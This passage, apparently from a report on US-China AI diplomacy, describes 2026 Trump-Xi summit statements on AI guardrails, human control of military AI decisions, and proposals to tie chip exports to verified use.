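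The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the American term. A treaty that limited "super intelligence" would therefore need to define the term carefully.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed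 that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

Just before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers used their chips, governments could replace broad bans with conditions on use. China would then have a practical reason to accept inspections, since they would give it access to chips it can't buy now.
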